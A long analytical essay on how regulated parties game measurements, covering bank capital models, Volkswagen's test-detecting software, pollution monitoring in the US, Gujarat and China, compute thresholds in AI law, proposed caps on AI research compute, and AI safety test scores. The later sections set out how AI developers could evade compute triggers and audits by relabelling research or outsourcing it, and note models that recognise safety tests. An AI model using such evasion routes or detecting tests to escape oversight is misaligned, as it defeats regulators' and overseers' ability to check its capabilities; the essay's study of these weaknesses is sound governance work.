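Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are 1,000 under the standard weights and 500 under its own models. With a capital requirement of 8%, the models alone would require capital of 40. The floor, at 72.5% of the standard figure, raises risk-weighted assets to 725 and required capital to 58. Reducing the models' result from 500 to 400 would no longer lower required capital. But a bank whose honest result is 900 can still gain by reporting 725, so the floor limits the gain from under-reporting but doesn't remove the incentive for banks whose honest result is above it.

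The floor also makes the requirement less sensitive to risk. Once it binds, any new company loan of 100 with a standard weight of 100% requires 5.8 of capital, regardless of the model's risk estimate. The bank then has a reason to choose the riskier borrower, as it did under the 1988 rules.

### Limits on what banks may model

The 2017 agreement also restricts the models themselves. Banks may no longer use their own models for operational risks such as fraud, or for shares they hold as investments. For loans to large companies and other banks, they may still estimate the probability of default but not how much they would lose in a default. This last limit fits the German evidence, in which banks understated risk by more when they could estimate more of the inputs.

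Another provision sets a minimum default probability of 0.05% for company loans, which seems too low to help much. In the lowest German group, the average reported probability was 0.06%, already above that minimum, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted.

For trading, the Basel Committee now requires banks' risk models to be tested for each trading desk as well as for the whole bank, by a unit independent of the traders. A desk that fails must use the standard calculation. If a risk has too few real market prices to be modelled reliably, the bank must treat it separately, usually by holding more capital against it. These restrictions remove the estimates that are hardest to check, but they also discard whatever the bank knew about those risks.

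Begley and colleagues suggest instead making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank under-reported, and comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for other banks in the same quarter. The comparison would protect honest banks when a crisis surprises everyone, but it will not reveal under-reporting if most banks do it at the same time.

### A simple second measure

The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposures, which are its assets plus certain other commitments, without weighting them by risk. The Basel minimum is 3%, so if the bank in the example has exposures of 1,800, it needs capital of at least 54 (ignoring differences in which kinds of capital count). The bank can't reduce this amount by changing its risk models. It is more than the requirement of 40 based on those models and less than the 58 required under the floor.

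A bank can still game the leverage ratio by shrinking its balance sheet just before a reporting date. The ratio also requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan of the same size to a struggling company, so it encourages risk-taking if it becomes the main limit on the bank. In late 2025 American regulators reduced the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks, partly because they thought it discouraged low-risk business such as trading government bonds. The ratio is meant to be a backstop that limits a bank only when the risk-weighted figure is implausibly low. Used this way, it forces a bank to manipulate two measures that fail in different ways.

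Under-reporting was less pronounced for German companies that had a public credit rating, possibly because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. But only 0.1% of the companies in the sample had one.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

Countries have adopted these remedies slowly and unevenly. The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. In the example, the bank currently needs capital of 44, instead of the 58 required under the full floor. The Union has postponed the new trading rules until January 2027. Britain plans to introduce most of the package in January 2027 and the new rules for trading models a year later.

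In the United States, a 2010 law already requires the largest banks to calculate their risk-weighted capital ratios both ways and meet the minimum under each, which works like a floor of 100%. On 19 March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to a law firm's summary on a Columbia Law School blog.

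## Pollution tests: the Volkswagen software and the Gujarat audit experiment

Instruments can measure a car's exhaust directly, so a carmaker, unlike a bank, has no risk model to adjust. But regulators can't measure every exhaust pipe and chimney all the time, so they rely on samples. A polluter that knows when a sample is due, or chooses who takes it, can make the sample cleaner than its usual emissions.

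### How a car recognised its test

For decades, American and European regulators approved new cars based on laboratory tests. A driver runs the car on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments collect the exhaust. The main American schedule takes about half an hour and covers 11 miles. Because every car follows the same schedule, regulators can compare models, and carmakers can check their own before they apply for approval. But the test differs from any real journey, because the car speeds up and slows down exactly as a published table prescribes and nobody turns the steering wheel.

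In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of exploiting these differences. According to its notice of violation, software in the company's diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect a test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the legal standard for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

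Running the controls fully uses extra fuel or, in some models, more of a urea solution that the owner has to refill. The software avoided this and still produced a passing result. In the simple model of gaming, this corresponds to a very high k, because once Volkswagen had written the program, disguising each additional car cost almost nothing. A regulator could not correct for it, since a disguised car and a clean one could give the same reading.

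DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery of the gap between test and road emissions to 2014, when West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed the test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so a diesel could evidently be clean on the road.

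Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not by themselves prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed the difference on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall of about 500,000 American cars to update their software. California's regulator repeated the measurements and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

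The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* limits the original accusation to four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) puts the number of these cars in the United States at about 482,000. A later notice about larger engines raised the total to about 590,000. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

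### Testing on the road

The EPA responded by telling carmakers that it would add tests, but not which ones. Carmakers can't program a car to recognise a test they don't know about, though honest ones also can't check their cars against it in advance.

Since September 2017, Europe has also required new car models to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads with a portable analyser attached. The route is split roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving. Traffic, hills and weather differ from one drive to the next, so software has no fixed pattern to match. AI developers face a similar problem with models that can recognise safety tests.

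The road test allows more pollution than the laboratory test. The laboratory limit for diesels is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The road limit for new models was 168 at first, 114 from 2020 and 88 from 2023. Part of this margin covers the error of portable instruments, and part gave carmakers time to adapt. The road test also applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker can still save money by controlling emissions less in severe cold or under hard acceleration.

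Emissions on the road seem to have fallen. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation found that diesels approved to the 80-milligram limit emitted about seven times that limit on the road. Roadside sensors in European cities, which analyse the exhaust of passing cars, have since recorded much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test. This evidence is fairly strong because a passing car has no easy way to detect the sensor. But it does not isolate the effect of the new test, because prosecutions and falling diesel sales also put pressure on carmakers in the same years.

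### Air monitors that record every sixth day

Polluters can also recognise a test by its date. The EPA sets limits for fine particles in outdoor air and judges each county by the readings of local monitors. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to change by hand. To save money, the EPA let many of them run only every sixth day, on a schedule it published in advance. Sampling every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily readings.

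*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellites to estimate pollution on the other five days. Particles in the air scatter and absorb sunlight, so a satellite can estimate how many there are. The study used estimates from 2001 to 2013 for the 10-by-10-kilometre square around each monitor. Weather does not follow a six-day cycle, and the monitored day falls on every day of the week in turn. If nobody responded to the monitoring schedule, pollution should have been about the same on monitored and unmonitored days.

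They were 1.6% cleaner on average, about the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. Zou found no gap around monitors that recorded every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor closed permanently. These comparisons make satellite error an unlikely explanation for the gap.

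A gap of 7% is enough to change a verdict. The annual limit in those years was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a county averages 14.9 on monitored days and 7% more on the others. It complies on paper, but its true average is about 15.8. (The example assumes that the satellite's percentages also hold at ground level. The satellite observes the whole column of air, once a day at about half past ten in the morning.)

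Zou's evidence suggests that polluters cut emissions on monitored days and emitted as usual on other days, rather than shifting pollution from one day to another. The monitoring schedule therefore made the air slightly cleaner than it would have been without monitoring, but only on one day in six, and the readings made the county's air look that much cleaner all year.

No single factory would gain much from this, because the EPA judges the whole county. Local governments have more at stake, since a county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Zou found that officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to pollute less, so officials can use them to lower the reading legally. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-products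 factories, which often run below capacity and can shift production more easily than a power station can.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) made similar comparisons for 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on off days at monitors that recorded every third day, which supports Zou's general point. The result for monitors on the six-day schedule was inconclusive, so the evaluation did not replicate his finding. In a separate check of individual sites, 36% of the 423 monitors with intermittent schedules had significantly worse air on off days, although some sites showed the reverse.

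The inspectors also found that pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. Since these monitors are supposed to run all the time, a published calendar cannot explain the difference. Local agencies can switch a monitor off for maintenance, and generally need to deliver only 75% of the scheduled readings. An agency could schedule maintenance for days when it expects high pollution. The inspectors found no proof that any agency had done this, but the EPA would have had difficulty noticing if one had. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, EPA staff examined about 20 data points, while the agency's particle data alone came to roughly 446,000 entries over the three years covered. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, propose a more systematic check. They use a local government's pollution warnings to identify the days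 when it expected bad air, then test whether its monitors were more likely to miss those days.

The EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 and agreed to build a screening tool. Its air office said its analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspectors. Industry representatives had also told the agency that adjusting production to the calendar would not be profitable.

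Keeping the calendar private may not help much. Anyone who learns one date in a six-day cycle can work out the rest, and local agencies still receive the calendar, even though Zou's evidence partly implicates local governments. Daily monitoring is a more reliable remedy and has spread. The share of fine-particle monitors that record intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

Polluters can also manipulate daily readings if they see them immediately. The inspectors describe a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby state monitor every five minutes and, according to a press report, allegedly adjusted its emissions to keep the readings low. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

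### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

If a regulator leaves the measuring to an independent auditor, it matters who hires the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

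The system's formal safeguards limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred an auditing firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Yet factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently no longer taking all the measurements. Manufacturers went to court to have the scheme abolished, complaining that the board did nothing with the reports. They lost in 2010, when the Gujarat High Court ordered the board to use the data (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016).

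Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the board. Their sample was all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for this type of audit, most of them textile plants. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

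- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements, half of the total, earned $1,050 per audit. The next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

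Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old rules. The auditors of these factories did not know this would happen, and the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the second reading.

### Readings just below the limit

The difference was clear for suspended particles, an air pollutant with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories complied, and 73% of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit.

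Readings can cluster just below a limit without false reporting, if factories clean up exactly as much as the law requires or if the authorities set the limit at a level that most factories already met. In either case, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too. Instead they were spread widely, with more very low readings and more high ones than the auditors' reports. Apparently some auditors reported a figure just under the limit even for clean factories, because inventing it cost less than measuring.

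The new rules removed most of the discrepancy. The table below covers all the pollutants in the main comparison, five in water and three in air.

| Rules | Within the limit according to auditors | Within the limit according to repeat measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The remaining false reports still tended to fall just below the limit. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new rules were in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

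Factories knew the date of an audit in advance, so some may have cleaned up for the day, as the American counties did. That could account for part of the 29-point difference. But factories under the new rules also knew the date and had more reason to prepare, and their difference was only 5 points. Most of the 29-point difference therefore seems to have come from the auditors.

The new rules changed how the same firms reported and did not just attract more honest people. Nine auditing firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules.

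### Less pollution, but mostly from the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories, including those that had never submitted an audit. They left out factories that were also in a separate trial of more frequent inspections. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, although that estimate is less certain, and air pollution did not change measurably.

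The average depends heavily on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against this because those factories had also polluted heavily in earlier measurements.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, which fits how the board punished violations. It threatened a factory with closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Factories therefore faced a high risk of these penalties only when readings were far above the limit, so even with accurate reports, all but the worst polluters had little reason to cut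 emissions further.

Many factories were also so far above the limit that a large improvement still left them in violation. The limit for one standard measure of organic pollution in water was 30 milligrams per litre, but the repeat measurements averaged 191 at factories whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits. They warn that these figures are far from definitive, partly because the estimate of what factories spent on cleaning up is incomplete.

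### What the trial cannot separate

Each factory under the new rules received all the changes, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that can afford only one change cannot use the trial to decide which to choose.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, repeat measurements would have to outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or return it to the factory as a discount. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

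The timing of the accuracy bonus offers some separate evidence of its effect. Under the new rules, the pollution that auditors reported fell from season to season during the first year. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began, while reports under the old rules hardly changed. Real pollution was probably falling, so the jump suggests that auditors became more truthful. However, the researchers did not assign the bonus by lottery, so something else that changed for the same factories at the same time could also have caused the jump.

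The audited party hired its auditor directly in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, and outside evaluators of AI models often depend on the developer for access.

### Adoption in Gujarat and across India

Gujarat adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the trial, reports that the board's leaders approved a revised scheme in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015. 3ie lists random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks by academic experts as parts of the scheme, but not a bonus for accuracy. Reported pollution had jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had helped. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, also describes random assignment as a requirement of the 2015 guidelines.

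In August 2025 the Indian government issued national rules for environmental audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says the rules provide for random assignment of auditors and are meant to supplement existing regulators' inspections. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

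Adoption does not show that the gains lasted. The trial ran for two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might weaken if the engineers who repeated the measurements began to collude with the auditors. This risk is probably greater in a permanent scheme, where the same people may check each other's work for many years. The board also has to keep punishing serious violations, because an accurate report changes a factory's behaviour only if it has consequences.

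### Automatic monitors in China

Regulators can also deal with a dishonest measurer by automating the measurement. Zou cites research on China by Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu as evidence that local governments hide pollution from national regulators. Chinese cities used to report their own air quality to the central government, which considered environmental results when judging local officials. From about 2013, the central government installed monitors that sent it their readings automatically.

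Cities switched on different dates, so the researchers could compare reported pollution just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, rose by about 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air is very unlikely to have become that much dirtier in each city on the day the new monitors started. Some of the increase may reflect better instruments rather than an end to false reports, but either way the earlier figures were far too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, which suggests that residents had relied on the old figures to decide whether to protect themselves.

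This research extends the Gujarat results from a few hundred factories to whole cities. It also shows a lasting change in reports, which the two-year trial could not. But the monitors measure neighbourhood air and do not identify which factory polluted it, so they do not replace audits.

Automatic monitors still need protection from tampering. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors' air intakes to lower the readings, and a court later sent several of the officials to prison.

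## AI rules triggered by computing power

Nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is before a developer has built it. Lawmakers have therefore based rules on the amount of computation used to train the model, which developers know in advance.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations. For most language models a good approximation is

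training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the trigger in European law. Two trillion more tokens would put it over. The developer has to choose both figures before training starts, so it knows beforehand which side of the line it will be on. An outsider can check the total roughly from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

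*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) quotes Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's case for basing rules on compute. They argue that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, that regulators can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Such rules also spare small developers, who can't afford the largest training runs.

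### The triggers in law

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Ways to change or contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can change the number or designate a smaller model |
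| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. Larger companies must also publish a safety framework | A state department recommends updates each year from 2027, but the legislature decides. A developer has no procedure for rebuttal |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The numbers are in the statute |

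Regulators can still designate a European developer's model if it stays just under 10²⁵, so the threshold matters less in Europe than in California, where a developer below 10²⁶ has none of these duties.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also appeared in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that no research had found models above this threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly wanted to cover the models that came after GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

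### How the count can fall while the risk stays

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the training run that produces its final model, 3 × 10²⁵ on versions it discards, and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating training data with another model. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the American trigger, but the final run alone is under it. European law counts the computing power used to generate the data. California's definition mentions the original run and later modifications, but leaves open whether the discarded versions and generated data count.

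Ball and Ramakrishnan list more questions of this kind. A training run may crash, restart from a saved copy and repeat some of the work. A model may go on learning after its release. In the hardest case, a model above the trigger discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the trigger. They think each question has several defensible answers, which gives companies room to keep a model just under the trigger.

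A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which takes far less compute than training the stronger model did. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct training costs of less than $6 million. They trained it partly on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, whose cost they left out of that figure. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula above its own training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European trigger. DeepSeek did not conceal its narrow accounting, since it stated that the cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

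*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also describes several ways to reuse an existing model. A developer can fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, or add parameters to it while keeping what it has already learned. If the law counts only the new work, the total leaves out most of the compute behind the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. A company could therefore add 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training to a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ and stay below that threshold.

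Splitting one job into several smaller ones has the same effect. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, just as banks call it structuring when a customer divides a large deposit to avoid a reporting requirement. They argue that cloud providers, which rent out the chips, could probably detect it. That wouldn't help with a developer that owns its data centres.

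Finally, a developer can move compute from training to use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering, and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A trigger based on training compute doesn't count this extra computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini, a smaller version, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

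### Avoidance and ordinary technical change

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable. OpenAI had apparently gained more from extra training in reasoning than from a larger initial run. OpenAI doesn't publish its compute totals, so Epoch's figures can't be checked against them. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

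Lawmakers relied on a relationship between compute and ability that held for one way of building models. It weakened when developers found another way, which did not require anyone to be evading a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the later stages of training once took about 1% of a model's training compute, and that observers now put the share at 10 to 20%. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law, this change is closer to the extremal type than to the adversarial one.

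Distillation is also well documented. Just Security, an American law and policy publication, describes February 2026 disclosures of industrial-scale distillation from American models, and similar attempts that Google found against its Gemini models. Much of this evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. It also concerns firms trying to catch up cheaply, which they would want to do even if no rule were triggered by computing power.

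None of these cases shows a developer deliberately keeping a model below a legal threshold, possibly because the stakes are still low. Compute seems fairly easy to rearrange, but a large company gains little by avoiding the duty to publish a framework and file some incident reports. It would gain much more by avoiding a rule that limited how fast it could develop its models, so the simple model of gaming would predict much more manipulation under such a rule.

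### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues propose seven accounting principles to close these gaps. The main one is to count all the computing power a developer uses on a project, including for discarded versions, generated data and the training of any teacher model. Their definition of a developer covers formal partners, so two companies can't each report half of the work.

Two exemptions limit what developers must count. They may leave out resources that others have released openly, because anyone can use these and the computing power used to make them is often impossible to trace. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the earlier computing power, regulators could still count anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. Developers may also leave out work that only reduces risks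 to society, such as testing for national security dangers, so that the rule doesn't discourage it.

Under the remaining principles, developers may estimate what they can't measure, but must justify estimates and exemptions in an itemised report that others can audit. Regulators should update the rules regularly and set separate triggers for compute and for cost. Generating data with a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer that pays people to write the data instead uses no compute on it but spends more money, and switching the other way has the opposite effect.

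The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends a narrower count that leaves out repeated calculations and discarded versions. There is a case for leaving out discarded versions, because they may add nothing to the finished model's abilities. Casper and colleagues answer that developers learn from the versions they discard, and that developers will shift more of a project's work into any activity that is exempt. They seem right about the incentive, but their own exemption for safety work has the same weakness. They partly acknowledge this when they warn of "safetywashing", which means presenting capability research as safety research. The principles also cover only development, so even a perfect count would miss what a model gains from using more computation to answer a question.

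### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, exceeds a set amount, instead of counting the compute used for each model. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems. The rules would then cover o1-mini as well as o1, along with company practices such as how a firm guards its research secrets.

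A company's total spending is harder to disguise than the size of one training run, because moving work from training to use, or from the final model to the model that teaches it, doesn't change the total. A spending condition can also cover companies without revenue. California and New York use revenue as a second condition, which would miss Safe Superintelligence, an American company that had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

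A company can still move spending to a partner or classify research as something else, so a regulator would need rules about affiliates similar to those for counting compute. The larger objection is that dangerous models may become cheap. A small firm that distils a leading model could reproduce much of what made the original worth regulating, yet might never spend close to the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company-level rules should be the only ones. A large company may also spend heavily on AI that is quite safe, but this seems a minor problem if the duties mostly concern disclosure.

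### A cap on the share of compute for research

The rules so far determine who has to report and test. In November 2026, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed using compute for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves. Their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

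The company would first log every job on its chips, recording the time used, the type of chip and the person or program responsible. It would then convert time on different chips into a common unit and classify each job. A job would count as "capabilities" if it made AI any more capable, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify it. Larsen and Dean give an example of this.

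| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including customer traffic later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. They call the figure rough, say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan, and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Governments would have to use the time to agree on something more durable. The estimate assumes that the cap reduces the compute used for AI progress, so a company that got around it would shorten the delay.

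A cap on research's share of a company's compute delays research without stopping it. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. By a rough calculation, if the company's total compute triples every year, research compute returns to its original amount after about 16 months, with the cap still in place. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share loses less ground than one might expect. The article counts this in favour of pacing, because it makes an American slowdown less likely to give China the lead, but it is also a reason not to expect too much delay.

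A cap on research has an advantage over a limit on training runs alone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if companies can't train large models but can keep experimenting, they will build up better methods they haven't yet used. Progress could then jump when regulators allow the next run, and someone could steal the methods in the meantime.

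### Meeting the cap by relabelling research

Suppose a company under a 15% cap really spends 45% of its compute on capabilities.

| Use of compute | Real share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 45% | 15% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 50% |
| Safety research | 10% | 20% |
| Monitoring and idle | 15% | 15% |

The company moves 20 points into customer service by letting a friendly outside firm run research on its models as a paying customer, then buying the results. It moves another 10 into safety research by relabelling work that teaches models to notice their own mistakes. Such work makes models safer, but also better at difficult tasks. Without inventing any jobs in the log, the company meets the cap on paper while doing three times as much capabilities research as the rule allows.

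The cap also depends on the total. If the company overstates the power of its older chips, which serve customers, the total rises and more research fits within 15%. Larsen and Dean would therefore publish the conversion rates between chips.

The same week, AI policy writer Anton Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that limits on inputs such as compute "seem fairly easy to game". He thinks these limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, and mentions that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested moving some of Meta's compute from research to serving users. Leicht also describes two other kinds of pacing, which are safety standards that a company must meet before it continues and limits on progress itself. He would combine all three in sequence.

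Dean and Larsen (2026) already concede much of this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the full version of the proposal, which appeared a day before Leicht's essay. They say their basic method would not withstand a company determined to get around it. They expect Goodhart's law to apply even without outright lies, especially through misclassified research and the use of other parties' compute. Companies would have to state that they do neither, in a document that carries penalties for false claims. This could be the safety framework California already requires at first, and financial reports later. With further measures, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, one that reported using 15% for research could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. That would still be a large cut from 66%. The 6% figure is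 a projection, and no company has yet tried to beat the system.

One of their checks is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company has classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of that compute is really used for capabilities research, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only 1% is, the chance falls to 26%. The sample would therefore probably reveal relabelling on the scale of the example, provided that readers can recognise it from descriptions the company wrote.

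How easily a company can relabel its research depends on how the rule defines capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss research that advances them. They note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, and they would drop the exemptions for safety work and product development if these proved too hard to judge. Without the exemptions, a company would have less opportunity to relabel its work, but also less reason to do safety research, which Casper and colleagues wanted to protect.

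Larsen and Dean also argue that other kinds of pacing need the same disclosures, because a company with secret chips could ignore a safety standard when using them, just as it could ignore a cap. Lifland similarly says auditors must check both the split that a company reports and whether it has compute they can't see. This is a good answer about hidden chips, but it doesn't fully answer Leicht, because a cap on research also requires someone to judge what each job was for, while a limit based on a model's measured abilities does not.

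Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), later compared the cap with a deployment lag in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. A lag would let a company use only models that had reached a certain age for its own research. They judged the cap about as good as the lag or slightly better, and would prefer both if politics allowed. The cap would slow research at once, while the lag would have more effect in the long run. A lag wouldn't end the relabelling, so auditors would still have to make sure that the company's newest model was not doing its research under a customer's name.

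## AI safety test scores that developers and models can change

Computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI model can do, so developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Their safety policies base precautions on the results. These tests measure danger more directly than computing power does, but developers, evaluators and the models themselves can all change the scores.

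### How a test produces a score

Choices at every step of a safety test affect the score. An evaluator collects tasks with known answers and picks a trigger, often a score that human experts reached. They then give the model instructions, tools and a limit on time or computation, let it attempt the tasks, and mark the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a 60-question multiple-choice test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons. The trigger is a score of 80%, and Astra scored 63%. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully. Counting those refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90%. The two scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so excluding the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI used the most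 cautious figure, 90%, which put Astra over the trigger.

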